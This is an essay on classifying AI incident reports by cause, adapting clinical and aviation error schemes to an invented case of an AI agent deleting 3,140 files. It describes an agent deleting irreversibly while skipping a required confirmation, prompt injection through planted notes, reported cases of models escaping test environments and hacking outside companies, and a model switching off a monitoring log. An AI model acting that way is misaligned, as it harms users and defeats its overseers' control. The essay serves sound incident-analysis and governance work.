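# Classifying AI failure reports by cause when intent and origin are unclear

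## What a failure report records and what a cause label claims

Failure classification means sorting failure reports by cause. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear operators have done it for decades, and AI developers, regulators and public databases now do it for AI. Someone reads a report, picks one or more categories from a list, and passes the result to the people who decide what to repair, whom to hold responsible and whether they must notify a regulator. With AI systems, the reader often has to pick a category before anyone knows who or what started the failure, or whether anyone intended it.

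Take an invented report about an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that let it act:

> A customer of a document-storage company asked the company's AI agent to "clear out the old project folders before the move". The agent read the folder index and several notes in the customer's workspace. It then permanently deleted 3,140 files, including contracts still in force. It did not ask the customer for confirmation, which the company's standing instructions to the agent require before any deletion.

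Four explanations fit. An outsider may have hidden an instruction in one of the notes, which the agent mistook for a command (security researchers call this prompt injection). The customer's request may have been too vague, since "old" can mean finished, superseded or untouched for a year. The company may have given the agent more power than the job needed. Or the model may have received a clear prohibition and gone ahead anyway.

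| Suspected cause | Repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Stop the agent from treating text in documents as commands; find whoever planted it | Agent developer, security staff |
| Unclear request | Make the agent list the folders and ask before it acts | Product designers |
| Excessive permissions | Take away the right to delete permanently; keep deleted files for a month | The company's administrators |
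| Ignored prohibition | Retrain and retest the model; put the confirmation check in ordinary software outside it | Model developer |

Picking the wrong cause leads to a repair that doesn't fix the problem. For example, a clearer request box does nothing to stop an attacker. The permissions row is different, because tighter permissions would have saved the files whichever of the other explanations was true. That is a good reason to fix permissions early, but it also means an investigator learns little from the label "excessive permissions" about what happened that afternoon.

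*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists among real harms a case in which an AI system "accidentally deleted all of a company's code". The word "accidentally" means that this description already includes a judgement about intent.

### The terms, applied to the deleted files

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm outside a deliberate test of that harm. The deletion meets this definition. If an employee had noticed the agent queuing the files and stopped it, the event would have been a near miss, which Wei and Heim define as an event that could have caused harm but did not. They count near misses as incidents, but not everyone does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that the OECD and the European Union base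 theirs on harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts "near harm". The same stopped deletion could therefore be included in one collection and absent from another.

A red-team finding is a failure that testers drew out on purpose, under conditions they chose and can repeat.

The observed failure is what the record shows the system or person did, before any explanation. Here the agent deleted 3,140 files without asking. Writing "The agent ignored its instructions" adds the assumption that the instructions reached the model intact. A contributing factor is a condition that made the failure possible or more likely, and one failure usually has several. The origin is the person, organisation, model or fault that started the events that led to the failure. If an outsider planted an instruction, the outsider is the origin and the agent's permission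 to delete files is a contributing factor.

Intent means whether the actor aimed at the act or at its harmful result. Someone can intend the act without intending the harm, like the customer who typed "clear out" and wanted only a deletion, whereas an attacker would have wanted both. A cause scheme, also called a causal taxonomy, is a fixed set of categories for why failures happened, with rules for using them. A rater is the person or language model that assigns those categories to reports.

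### Choosing where to stop asking why

When investigators name "the root cause" of a failure, they are usually choosing where to stop asking why. In the case of the deleted contracts, the agent issued the command because it took "old" to mean anything untouched for six months. It could act on that reading because there was no confirmation screen. The product team had dropped the screen to make the agent feel faster, and managers had rewarded speed. All of these explanations may be true, so whether an investigator blames the model or management depends on how far they keep asking. Investigators tend to stop when they run out of evidence, reach something they can fix or, less creditably, reach something that is someone else's responsibility.

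In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow the idea of a "chain of causes" from accident research and sort the causes into three groups. System factors come from training and design. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information around the agent. Cognitive errors are breakdowns in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. An insecure information source, an unclear request and excessive tool access are separate contextual factors in this scheme, and all three can be present in one event. The cognitive error is closest to the harm, but it arises because of the system and its context, so an analyst who names only the cognitive error leaves out the earlier causes.

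A counterfactual test counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test is good at ruling out irrelevant factors but bad at singling out one cause. If an agent's deletion of files required both a planted instruction and permission to delete, both count as causes. The test can also fail to identify any cause. Suppose the vague request alone would have led the agent to delete the files, and so would the planted note alone. Removing either one would not have prevented the deletion, so the test wrongly excludes both.

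Real investigations don't always find a single root cause. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and the model became excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's account, in which changes that had each looked beneficial alone "may have played a part" once combined. "Root cause" is harmless shorthand when one factor matters far more than the rest. Otherwise, a rater who uses the phrase should explain why they stopped looking for further causes at that point.

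### Findings and incidents as evidence

Suppose testers build a copy of the storage product, plant a hidden instruction in a note, and make the same request 200 times. The agent deletes protected files in 14 runs, a rate of 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 11%. They remove the planted text, run the request another 200 times, and see one deletion. In this hypothetical finding, everyone knows who planted the instruction, and anyone with the setup can repeat the test. Because the testers counted every attempt, they can report how often the failure occurred. Because only the planted text changed between the two batches, they have good grounds for calling it a cause.

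The incident report usually includes none of this. It describes one deletion. Nobody knows how many other customers made similar requests without trouble, so the failure rate can't be calculated. The company may have updated the model since, and the attacker, if there was one, is unidentified. How much an investigator can recover depends on which logs the company kept.

But findings depend on what testers choose to try. The 7% applies to an attack the testers wrote, in conditions they picked, so it is not an estimate of how often customers lose files. Sidhu and colleagues argue more generally that testing before release covers failures people anticipate, while real use produces others. A database that pools findings with incidents will therefore overstate the frequency of whichever attack its red teams prefer. Each record needs a field that marks it as a finding or an incident.

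Some events start as tests and end as incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a similar case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run. Both are incidents as defined here because the testers set out to measure hacking ability, and harming outside companies was not part of the test.

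### When a reporting duty turns on cause

The difference between a test and an incident matters in law, as does the cause a rater records. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, to report these incidents. Under the wording in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, the report is due immediately after the provider "has established a causal link" between the system and the incident. It is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or sooner for the gravest harms, so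 a provider cannot delay indefinitely by never establishing a link.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes that an incident counts as a cause of a particular harm if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have, without the incident. The cause can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a physician then chooses the wrong treatment. The draft limits causation to intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes incidents due to users' unexpected errors.

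If the agent in the deleted-contracts case counted as high-risk and the loss as serious harm to property, a rater who wrote "model ignored a prohibition" would be describing a reportable incident, while one who wrote "customer gave a mistaken instruction" about the same loss might be describing an exempt one. The rater probably works for the provider, which has an interest in which label is chosen.

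Most of these rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review (July 2026), in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", reported that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives the earlier date for one of these duties, the fundamental rights impact assessment. The original timetable had Article 73 starting on 2 August 2026, but because it binds only providers of high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect before the postponed duties begin.

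A separate reporting duty covers the most powerful general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the other harms. For infrastructure and deaths, a "reasonable suspicion" of causality is enough to start the process, which requires much less evidence than an established link. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face, but according to Fischer and Presta, the Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

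Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Herbosch says it did. Fischer and Presta say this is unclear, because the attack arguably caused none of the four listed harms and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems".

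California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, depends even more on judgements of cause. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues single out this fourth kind because it can apply before anyone is harmed.

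A model working inside its developer's offices might switch off a monitoring log halfway through a task. A rater could label that observed failure "faulty clean-up step" or "concealment". Only concealment could bring the event under the clause, and to choose it the rater has to decide what the model's action was for. The rater must also decide what any surrounding test was for, because the exemption depends on the test's design. The definition of catastrophic risk requires a further judgement of cause. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly lists an exclusion for harm done in combination with other software where the model "did not materially contribute".

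So far the clause has covered few incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the Hugging Face hack fell below the reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta judged that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition by 30 November 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 use essentially the same definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that legislators extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Whether an incident is reportable would then depend less on interpreting a model's purposes, but there would be many more reports.

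Legal consequences also change what people are willing to write. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because a company that fears a fine has reason not to volunteer what it knows. The same fear can influence the cause label in a report the company does file.

### Four tests for a label

What, then, would make a cause label defensible to someone who did not choose it and may not like it?

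A cause label should rest on stated evidence. A rater who writes "hidden instruction" should be able to point to the text of the instruction and the note that contains it. A second rater with the same report and the same rules should also arrive at the same label. Researchers measure this with kappa, a score for agreement beyond chance. They also have to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable once it is known.

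A cause label should allow for uncertainty. "Undetermined" should mean that someone examined the evidence and could not settle the cause, which is different from "not yet examined". The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy for AI incidents partly allows for uncertainty by having raters mark each label "known" or "potential", as Sidhu and colleagues describe it. The label should also be specific enough that a reader knows what to change to prevent similar failures.

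These tests conflict. Two raters will readily agree on "human error", but that label helps prevent almost nothing. "The model gave too much weight to commands found in documents, because of its fine-tuning data" would help a developer know where to look, but few reports contain the evidence for it, and few pairs of raters would choose it independently. Sidhu and colleagues list a version of this conflict among the field's open problems, asking whether categories can cover every case without overlap and still be specific enough to be informative.

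For the deleted contracts, a defensible first entry might record the observed failure as the permanent deletion of 3,140 files without confirmation. It would list one known contributing factor, that the agent's account could delete files permanently, and cite the account settings as the source. It would list as a potential factor that the request did not say which folders. Hidden instruction, origin and intent would all be marked "not yet examined". The company can remove the account's permission to delete permanently the same day, while somebody reads the notes.

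## Categories from clinical incident reporting

Hospitals have for years split failure reports into parts, as the entry for the deleted contracts does. Clinicians designed their schemes for wrong drugs, falls and broken equipment, but as in AI investigations, the person who writes the report usually knows what happened and often doesn't know why.

### Separate fields for what happened and why

The World Health Organization's 2009 International Classification for Patient Safety has ten classes of information. *Examining markers of safety in homecare* groups them into the incident and its outcome, the context, and prevention and recovery. Four of the classes are most relevant to cause.

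An incident type is a group of similar events, such as medication errors or falls. *Characterizing patient details-related challenges from health information technology-related incident reports* (Jabin, Pan and Nilsson, 2024) quotes the WHO definition of contributing factors, which covers anything that someone thinks played a part in the incident. The outcome is the effect on the patient. *Parental involvement in paediatric patient safety incidents in general practice* defines mitigating factors as whatever stopped or slowed the incident's progress toward harming the patient.

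Because the fields are separate, a rater can fill in one and leave another open. If a patient receives the wrong drug, the incident type is a medication error whether the label was misleading or the nurse was rushed. A hospital can therefore count its medication errors before it knows what caused them. An AI scheme that listed "data loss" and "hidden instruction" as alternatives would lose this advantage, because a rater would have to choose between recording what happened and recording why.

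The WHO's own list of 13 incident types does not fully separate events from causes. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* (De Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) gives examples of each type, and those for resources and organisational management include understaffing, which sounds more like a cause than an event. It helps that raters may assign several types to one report. One incident can also be a contributing factor to another. In the storage company's case, someone planting an instruction in a customer's notes could be recorded as an incident and also listed as a contributing factor in the record of the deletion.

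Even when a report has separate fields, each one needs to be filled in carefully. Jabin (2026) coded one hospital failure under five schemes in *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data*. The central monitoring system in a heart intensive care unit lost its server connection twice in one day, and nobody noticed until staff tried to review the recordings at 4 pm. Under the WHO classification, Jabin coded the failure as an information incident with delayed detection. The contributing factors included the failed connection and the lack of an automatic alert.

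Two other entries are doubtful. Jabin listed a trained staff member who tried to restart the system as a mitigating factor, but the restart failed, so it is unclear what this mitigated. The outcome entry is "No harm (outcome unknown)", which combines two different findings. The lost recordings might have shown whether a patient's heart rhythm had gone wrong. Williams, Edwards and colleagues (2015), in *Harms from discharge to primary care*, avoided this problem by making "unclear" a separate category on the harm scale, which they used for 44 of 598 reports.

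### A rule against guessing

Williams and colleagues used an early version of a coding system from Cardiff University, now called PISA, short for "patient safety". Its developers built it from reports in general practice and community care. Raters give each report one to four codes for what happened and one to four for why, in chronological order, and then code the harm.

PISA's most useful feature for AI work is that it bars raters from inferring what a report doesn't say. In *Patient safety in prisons*, McFadzean, Davies and colleagues (2023) applied the system to a year of reports from English prisons, and their raters coded only "explicit content". If a report described a missed dose and gave no reason, the raters recorded only the missed dose.

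Of 4,112 reports, 3,652 described a safety incident clearly enough to code. McFadzean and colleagues found at least one contributing factor in 2,982 of these, yet they sent only 1,529 to expert workshops, although the criterion was whether a report contained enough information to determine the contributing factors. They do not explain the gap. Even using the higher figure, 670 reports described a known event with no identifiable cause.

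The rule limits what raters can infer, but reporters can still guess at causes. Staff who report to the national database used in both studies are asked to write what happened and why they think it happened. If a nurse writes that a colleague was tired, a PISA rater can code tiredness because it is explicit in the report. If a journalist writes that an AI "went rogue", a rater following the same rule could code that guess as the cause. A record of an AI failure therefore needs to include who claimed each cause and the evidence for it.

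### Building a causal tree

Dutch hospitals often use a method called PRISMA, in which an analyst draws a tree of causes before choosing any category. As Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues (2009) describe it in *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments*, the analyst writes the event at the top and its direct causes below, then keeps asking why each cause happened until there is no more objective information. The last cause on each branch is a root cause. In *Delayed Recognition of Deterioration of Patients in General Wards*, the analyst also stops on reaching a cause outside the hospital.

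The analyst then codes each root with the Eindhoven Classification Model, which has 20 subcategories. Four groups cover technical, organisational, human and patient-related causes, and a final code covers any others. Smits and colleagues added rules that keep reporters' presumptions about causes out of the tree and exclude missing safeguards as causes. For example, when two staff members ordered the same blood test, an automatic warning would have prevented the duplicate, but the department had no such system, so they did not count its absence as a root cause.

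One prison report in McFadzean and colleagues' paper shows how the method works. A patient ran out of anti-epileptic medicine and told the nurses, but there was no prescription to renew. Staff obtained one and faxed it to the pharmacy, which had no stock that day. The medicine arrived two days later, after the patient had had three seizures.

The report does not explain why there was no prescription. Suppose an analyst interviews the nurse and learns that the nurses and the doctor's office each thought the other handled renewals. Suppose the analyst then finds that the clinic's written procedure requires renewal a week in advance but does not name anyone to do it. The tree would look like this:

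- **Event:** the patient missed anti-epileptic medicine and had three seizures.
  - There was no valid prescription when the medicine ran out.
    - Nurses and the doctor's office each relied on the other to renew it.
      - The written procedure did not name who should. *Root: protocols (organisational).*
  - The pharmacy had no stock. *Root: external (organisational).*

On the first branch, an analyst who stopped after the nurse's interview would have coded the root cause as "coordination", a human cause that covers tasks left undone because everyone thought someone else had done them. Reading the procedure as well changes the classification from human to organisational.

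The second branch ends with the pharmacy having no stock, assuming a separate company runs the pharmacy, because that company has to find out why. An automatic reminder about expiring prescriptions would have helped, but if the clinic never had one, the analyst does not code a technical cause. There is no patient-related root cause either, because the patient warned the staff and did nothing to obstruct treatment.

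Without the interview, the first branch would have ended at "no valid prescription", with no good grounds for choosing between a human and an organisational code. A PISA rater would have recorded the missing prescription, the empty pharmacy shelf and the seizures, and left the reason for the missing prescription blank.

Smits and colleagues analysed 522 events from ten Dutch emergency departments and found 845 root causes, of which 60% were human, 25% organisational and 11% technical. The human share was probably raised by their rule of excluding suspicions, because staff can say what a colleague did but often have only suspicions about management or equipment design. Investigators of AI failures who adopt the same rule should expect a similar bias towards "model error", because logs record what the model did but seldom record why a manager approved its permissions.

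### The deleted files in the same tree

Suppose the storage company investigates its deleted contracts and finds that several of the suspected causes contributed: a planted instruction, an ambiguous request, a model that did not follow its instruction to ask first, and the removal of the confirmation screen. It also learns that the product's design allowed the agent only to move files to a recycle bin, but the agent could delete them permanently because an administrator had given its account wider rights.

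| Root cause | Nearest Eindhoven code | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation screen removed for speed | Management priorities (organisational) | All of it |
| Account set up against the design | Construction (technical) | All of it |
| Ambiguous request | Patient-related | Some: the customer stands in for the patient, but patients don't normally operate the equipment |
| Planted instruction | External (human) | The location, but not the intent |
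| Model did not follow its instruction | External (technical) | The location, but not the reason |

The organisational and technical codes transfer well because they describe companies, and a software company can put speed ahead of safety just as a hospital can. The rule about missing safeguards does not cover the removed confirmation screen, because somebody decided to remove it. The analyst can put that decision in the tree, but would not count the lack of a screen as a cause if the company had never had one.

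The code for the planted instruction is much less satisfactory. PRISMA is a method for unintended events, and its external human code covers "human failures" outside the organisation. Smits and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who was operating and forgot to hand over a pager. The attacker in the storage case acted deliberately. Using this code would group the attack with the forgotten pager, and a company that counted its codes could not tell how many attacks it had suffered.

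The human codes are a poor fit for the model's own behaviour because they rest on a theory of how people act from practised skill, from rules or from knowledge. Some codes still describe behaviour that looks similar. "Verification", for example, covers a failure to assess a situation fully before acting, such as not checking a patient's wristband, and an agent that deletes files without asking seems to do the same. Other codes are harder to apply. A "slip" is a lapse in a highly developed skill, and a rater could not tell from the storage company's logs whether the model had the skill and lapsed or never had it. "Tripping" covers failures of whole-body movement, so it does not apply to a language model.

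"External (technical)" avoids those assumptions, but an analyst who chooses it goes no further. The storage company bought its model from another firm, and someone trying to prevent another deletion would want to continue the investigation there. Emergency departments had the same problem, as 46% of the root causes that Smits and colleagues found were external. They recommended that departments discuss such causes jointly. They also warned that staff may find it safer to report other people's errors than their own, and a company may likewise find it safer to point to its supplier.

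*Unplanned return presentations of older patients to the emergency department* used an extended version of the model with a separate group for disease-related causes, since an older patient may return because an illness got worse rather than because someone made a mistake. An AI version would need at least two more groups, one for deliberate acts by outsiders and one for AI behaviour whose cause is unknown.

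### Human or machine?

Many hospital failures involve software, which the general schemes cover in little detail. In *An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents* (2010), Magrabi, Ong and colleagues built a classification from incident reports. They searched 42,616 incidents from one Australian state, found 99 that involved computers, and sorted the 117 problems in them into 32 types. Raters first decide whether a problem lies with the machine or its user, then choose a narrower category. According to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Classification tool for health service organisations* (2020), the international standards body ISO adopted the classification in 2019 as the basis for a specification on reporting the safety of health software.

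The first decision is often harder than it looks. In another of the prison reports, a prisoner had two prescriptions, one from a previous prison and one from the current doctor. The electronic record did not show that the first came from elsewhere, so a nurse might have given a double dose. A doctor wrote the second prescription, which suggests a human problem, but showing where the first came from would have prevented it.

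Jabin (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, discusses a similar case, in which a physician's order goes through twice because of how the software and the work are set up. Depending on the scheme, a rater could call it a medication error, a use error, a workflow issue or a design fault. Jabin argues that "use error" tends to become the default because a user's action is easier to observe than the design that prompted it.

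The split between human and machine problems also varies with who sends the reports. In the Australian incidents, which health professionals reported, 55% of problems were machine-related and 45% concerned human-computer interaction. Two years later, *Using FDA reports to inform a classification* (Magrabi, Ong and colleagues, 2012) applied nearly the same scheme to a US database of medical device reports, where 96% of problems were machine-related and 4% concerned the interface. People report to a device database when they suspect a device, so machine problems will dominate it regardless of how well American clinicians use computers.

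Some of the categories fit the storage company's agent. The Australian Commission's version has one for local configuration, with the example of a badly set-up system that lets a doctor order the same drug twice. An account with the wrong deletion rights belongs there. The "permissions" category fits less well than its name suggests, because its example is clinicians who could not see test results they needed, whereas the agent had too much access. The category for unauthorised access includes both a user who forgot to log off and a hacker who stole patient records, so it does not distinguish cases by intent either.

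The larger difficulty is that the first question does not fit agents. The classification assumes that people enter information and act on it, while machines store and display it, but an agent is a machine that does the user's part. When an agent deletes the wrong files, the error resembles a user's wrong entry, but no user made it. A rater who answers "machine" then finds categories for wrong displays, slow networks and failed connections, but none for a wrong action. For agents, it would be better to ask which person or system took the action, and to record separately what made it possible.

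### Labels before and after an investigation

In *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden*, Jabin, Steen and colleagues (2023) coded the same incidents twice to test how far a first judgment of human or technical cause can be trusted. In Sweden, when a health worker reports an incident with a health-IT system, the manufacturer must investigate it. The researchers obtained 38 reports from June 2019 to June 2021, all of which manufacturers had investigated, and excluded one that did not concern health IT. Two raters applied the health-IT classification to the reporter's description and then to the manufacturer's later account, and at each stage labelled the contributing factor as human or technical.

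The type of problem changed in 22 of the 37 reports. Many of these changes replaced a symptom with an explanation. "No output" labels, meaning that the expected information did not appear, fell from 11 under the reporters' descriptions to one under the manufacturers' accounts, while "system configuration" labels rose from 4 to 11. In one case, staff accurately described what they saw and thought that information was missing from a patient's record, but the system was withholding it by default to comply with privacy law.

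The human or technical label is a clearer test, because it is a claim about cause at both stages. Raters could assign it both times in 32 reports:

| Label from the reporter's description | Technical afterwards | Human afterwards | Both afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical (25 reports) | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| Human (7 reports) | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The label changed in 15 of the 32 incidents, or 47%. (Jabin and colleagues describe the 15 as "over two-thirds" of the incidents, which does not match their table.) Every report first labelled purely human was relabelled. In one of them, a patient's record went out with someone else's summary because the software had mixed up its messages, though the error looked like a clerical mistake.

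The label changes mostly cancelled out in the totals. Across all the reports, technical labels fell from 28 to 24 and human labels rose from 8 to 10. A safety team that set its priorities from the first labels would have had roughly the right proportion of incidents in each category, but many of the individual incidents would have been in the wrong one.

The two raters agreed closely at both stages, so careless coding is unlikely to explain the changes. The new labels are not necessarily more accurate, though, because the later account came from the manufacturer, which has a reason to blame human error. Eight labels moved towards human error, but seven moved wholly or partly towards the manufacturer's own product, which suggests that self-interest does not fully explain the changes. Nobody independent established the true cause, and 32 reports, all chosen because an investigation had finished,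 are too few to give a general rate of error.

Labels for consequences were much steadier, changing in only four reports. This is a practical reason to use the WHO's separate fields, which would let an AI incident database publish the outcome early and keep the cause provisional. The database should also keep the first cause label when an investigator replaces it. If a developer's account later changes "model fault" to "user error", readers need to see both labels and who supplied each one.

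### When the report is a screenshot

Clinical schemes work as well as they do partly because of the people who supply the reports. In the Dutch emergency departments, staff received instruction before the study began, and the reporter was directly involved in 83% of events. A researcher interviewed the reporters, usually within a few days. The workplace also stayed the same. An analyst who suspected a bad procedure could read it, and could combine at least 50 events from one department into a profile of its weaknesses. Fifty AI incidents from different companies and model versions would not show the weaknesses of any one system.

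Even official reports on medical AI fall well short of the Dutch standard. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. All of them lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. Two were labeled "death" although their narratives described deaths unrelated to the device. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) found that 148 of 429 reports (34.5%) had too little information to tell whether AI had contributed.

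Public reports of AI incidents often start with less information. Suppose the only record of the deleted contracts is a screenshot that the customer posted online with the caption "AI went rogue". The screenshot shows the agent's message that it has deleted 3,140 files.

A rater can still record the incident type, since the report describes data loss. The rater can record the outcome only in part, because the number comes from the agent's message and nobody has checked it against the storage system. Under PISA's rule, a rater can record "went rogue" only as the customer's claim. The report mentions no mitigating factor, but there may have been one, since the company could have restored the files an hour later.

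The Eindhoven tree in this case has only the event at the top and perhaps one box below it, "the agent issued a deletion command". Nobody knows the cause, so the rater should choose "undetermined" once someone has examined the screenshot and looked for more evidence. The "unclassifiable" code is for a cause that fits no other category. The human or machine question can be answered "machine", but that only repeats that an AI agent was involved.

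A good news story can support more than this. If a reporter quotes a named engineer confirming that the agent's account could delete files permanently, a rater can record that as a contributing factor and cite the engineer. The rater should record an unnamed expert's theory about the model's training as a claim, like the customer's caption.

It is better to keep AI incident reports with little detail and count their types and outcomes, but leave them out of any statistics about causes. In a clinical study, Williams and colleagues excluded 28 of 644 reports because the narrative was missing or too short. Excluding AI incident reports for the same reason could lose far more of them, and would especially remove cases where the company released nothing.

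Even the counts of incident types depend on the source of the reports. De Feijter and colleagues classified staff reports, patient complaints and reviews of dead patients' charts from a single Dutch hospital. Rude or inappropriate behaviour made up 22.2% of the items in complaints and 0.3% of those in staff reports. Problems with diagnosis made up 16% of the items from chart reviews and 0.8% of those from staff reports. News stories and screenshots of AI failures are closer to complaints than to staff reports, since they record what people outside the company noticed and objected to. A developer's internal logs will contain a different mixture of incidents, so a database that includes both public reports and internal logs should count them separately.

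## Categories from human error research and human reliability analysis

The Eindhoven model's human codes, which fit the storage company's agent poorly, draw on decades of research into how people make errors. That research also shaped aviation's cause schemes and human reliability analysis, a set of methods for identifying how people fail at tasks and estimating how often. Nuclear operators use these methods to estimate how likely a control-room crew is to miss a step, even if no crew has missed it yet. Parts of this work are useful for AI failures with unclear causes, but many of its categories require a rater to know what someone meant to do.

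### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason devised the error types that many later schemes use. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of the book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts errors by asking three questions in order:

1. Did the person intend to act? If not, the event was an involuntary action and does not count as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If not, the person made a slip (doing something other than what they meant to do) or a lapse (forgetting to do it).
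3. Did the actions achieve what the person wanted? If not, the person probably made a mistake, which means that the plan itself was inadequate.

Reason divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. In a rule-based mistake, someone misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or fails to apply a good one. A knowledge-based mistake happens in a situation so new that the person has no rule for it. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule.

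Reason's medical examples make the types look easy to tell apart. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because they don't know that kidney patients need it adjusted has made a knowledge-based mistake.

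Suppose a rater has only the patient's chart, which shows 5 milligrams where 0.5 was correct. The physician may have meant to write 0.5, or may have believed that 5 was the right dose, and the chart would look the same either way. The difficulty comes from Reason's 1990 definition of error, which the training course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes. An error occurs when a planned sequence of activities "fails to achieve its intended outcome" and the failure is not due to chance. A rater cannot apply that definition without a view of what the person intended.

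Investigators of human error can often ask the person involved what they intended. In 1982, a double-decker bus in Wales lost its top deck under a low railway bridge, and six people died. The driver, who normally took that route in a single-decker, told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus." James Reason classifies the error as a strong habit intrusion, a slip in which a familiar routine takes over. Without the testimony, an investigator could not have ruled out a mistake, such as misjudging the height of the bridge.

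The storage company's agent skipped the confirmation that its standing instructions required, and at least three of Reason's labels fit the log:

- It was a lapse if the agent was going to ask and lost track of the step.
- It was a rule-based mistake if the agent treated the customer's request as the confirmation.
- It was a violation if the agent took the rule into account and went ahead anyway.

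Reason observes that failing to follow a standard procedure "can be both an error and a violation". A rater who picks one of the three categories from the log alone is therefore guessing at intent, even if the form's field is labelled "error type".

### The four levels of HFACS

*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) describes HFACS, a scheme with four levels, the lowest of which is the operator's error. Shappell and Wiegmann developed it from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. They started from Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese and an accident happens when holes in several slices line up. Reason had not specified what the holes were, so Shappell and Wiegmann categorised them.

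Cohen (2017), in *A Human Factors Approach for Identifying Latent Failures in Healthcare Settings*, illustrates the levels with an imagined nurse who has 20 years of experience and forgets to give a life-sustaining drug to one of seven patients. The table shows that case beside the deleted contracts.

| Level | What it covers | The nurse | The deleted contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by the operator | Forgot the drug | The agent deleted files without asking |
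| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The operator's condition, teamwork, equipment and surroundings | Had spent the night in the emergency room with a sick daughter | A vague request and a planted instruction |
| Unsafe supervision | Oversight, scheduling and known problems left alone | A supervisor scheduled a trainee without a mentor, so the nurse had to help | An administrator gave the agent's account wider rights than the design allowed |
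| Organisational influences | Budgets, climate and procedures | The hospital could not afford more staff | Managers rewarded speed, and the product team dropped the confirmation screen |

If the hospital disciplined the nurse, it would still have too few staff, and another tired nurse could make the same error. The upper levels apply to AI companies as readily as the Eindhoven model's organisational codes do.

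At the lowest level of HFACS, raters choose among three kinds of error and two kinds of violation. Skill-based errors correspond roughly to slips and lapses, and decision errors to mistakes. Perceptual errors occur when someone acts on a false impression. For example, pilots approaching a runway at night over dark, featureless ground can feel that they are higher than they are. Shappell and Wiegmann code the pilot's response as the error and treat the illusion as a precondition.

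The HFACS division between preconditions and unsafe acts works well for a planted instruction. An analyst can record the planted text as a precondition and the agent's deletion as the unsafe act. But HFACS has no category for the outsider who planted the text. A violation in HFACS is "willful disregard" of the rules by someone inside the organisation, such as a pilot or supervisor.

Violations raise the question of intent again, and a rater must also decide whether each one was routine or exceptional. Routine violations are habitual, and people in authority tolerate them. A driver who always does 64 mph in a 55 mph zone commits routine violations, while a single drive at 105 mph is exceptional. Shappell and Wiegmann conclude that an investigator who finds a routine violation must "by definition" look for the supervisors who failed to enforce the rule. A rater who applies this lowest-level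 label is therefore also making a claim about supervision. For an AI agent, testers could check whether a violation is habitual by running the same task many times. Only the company's own records could show whether anyone knew about the violations and allowed them.

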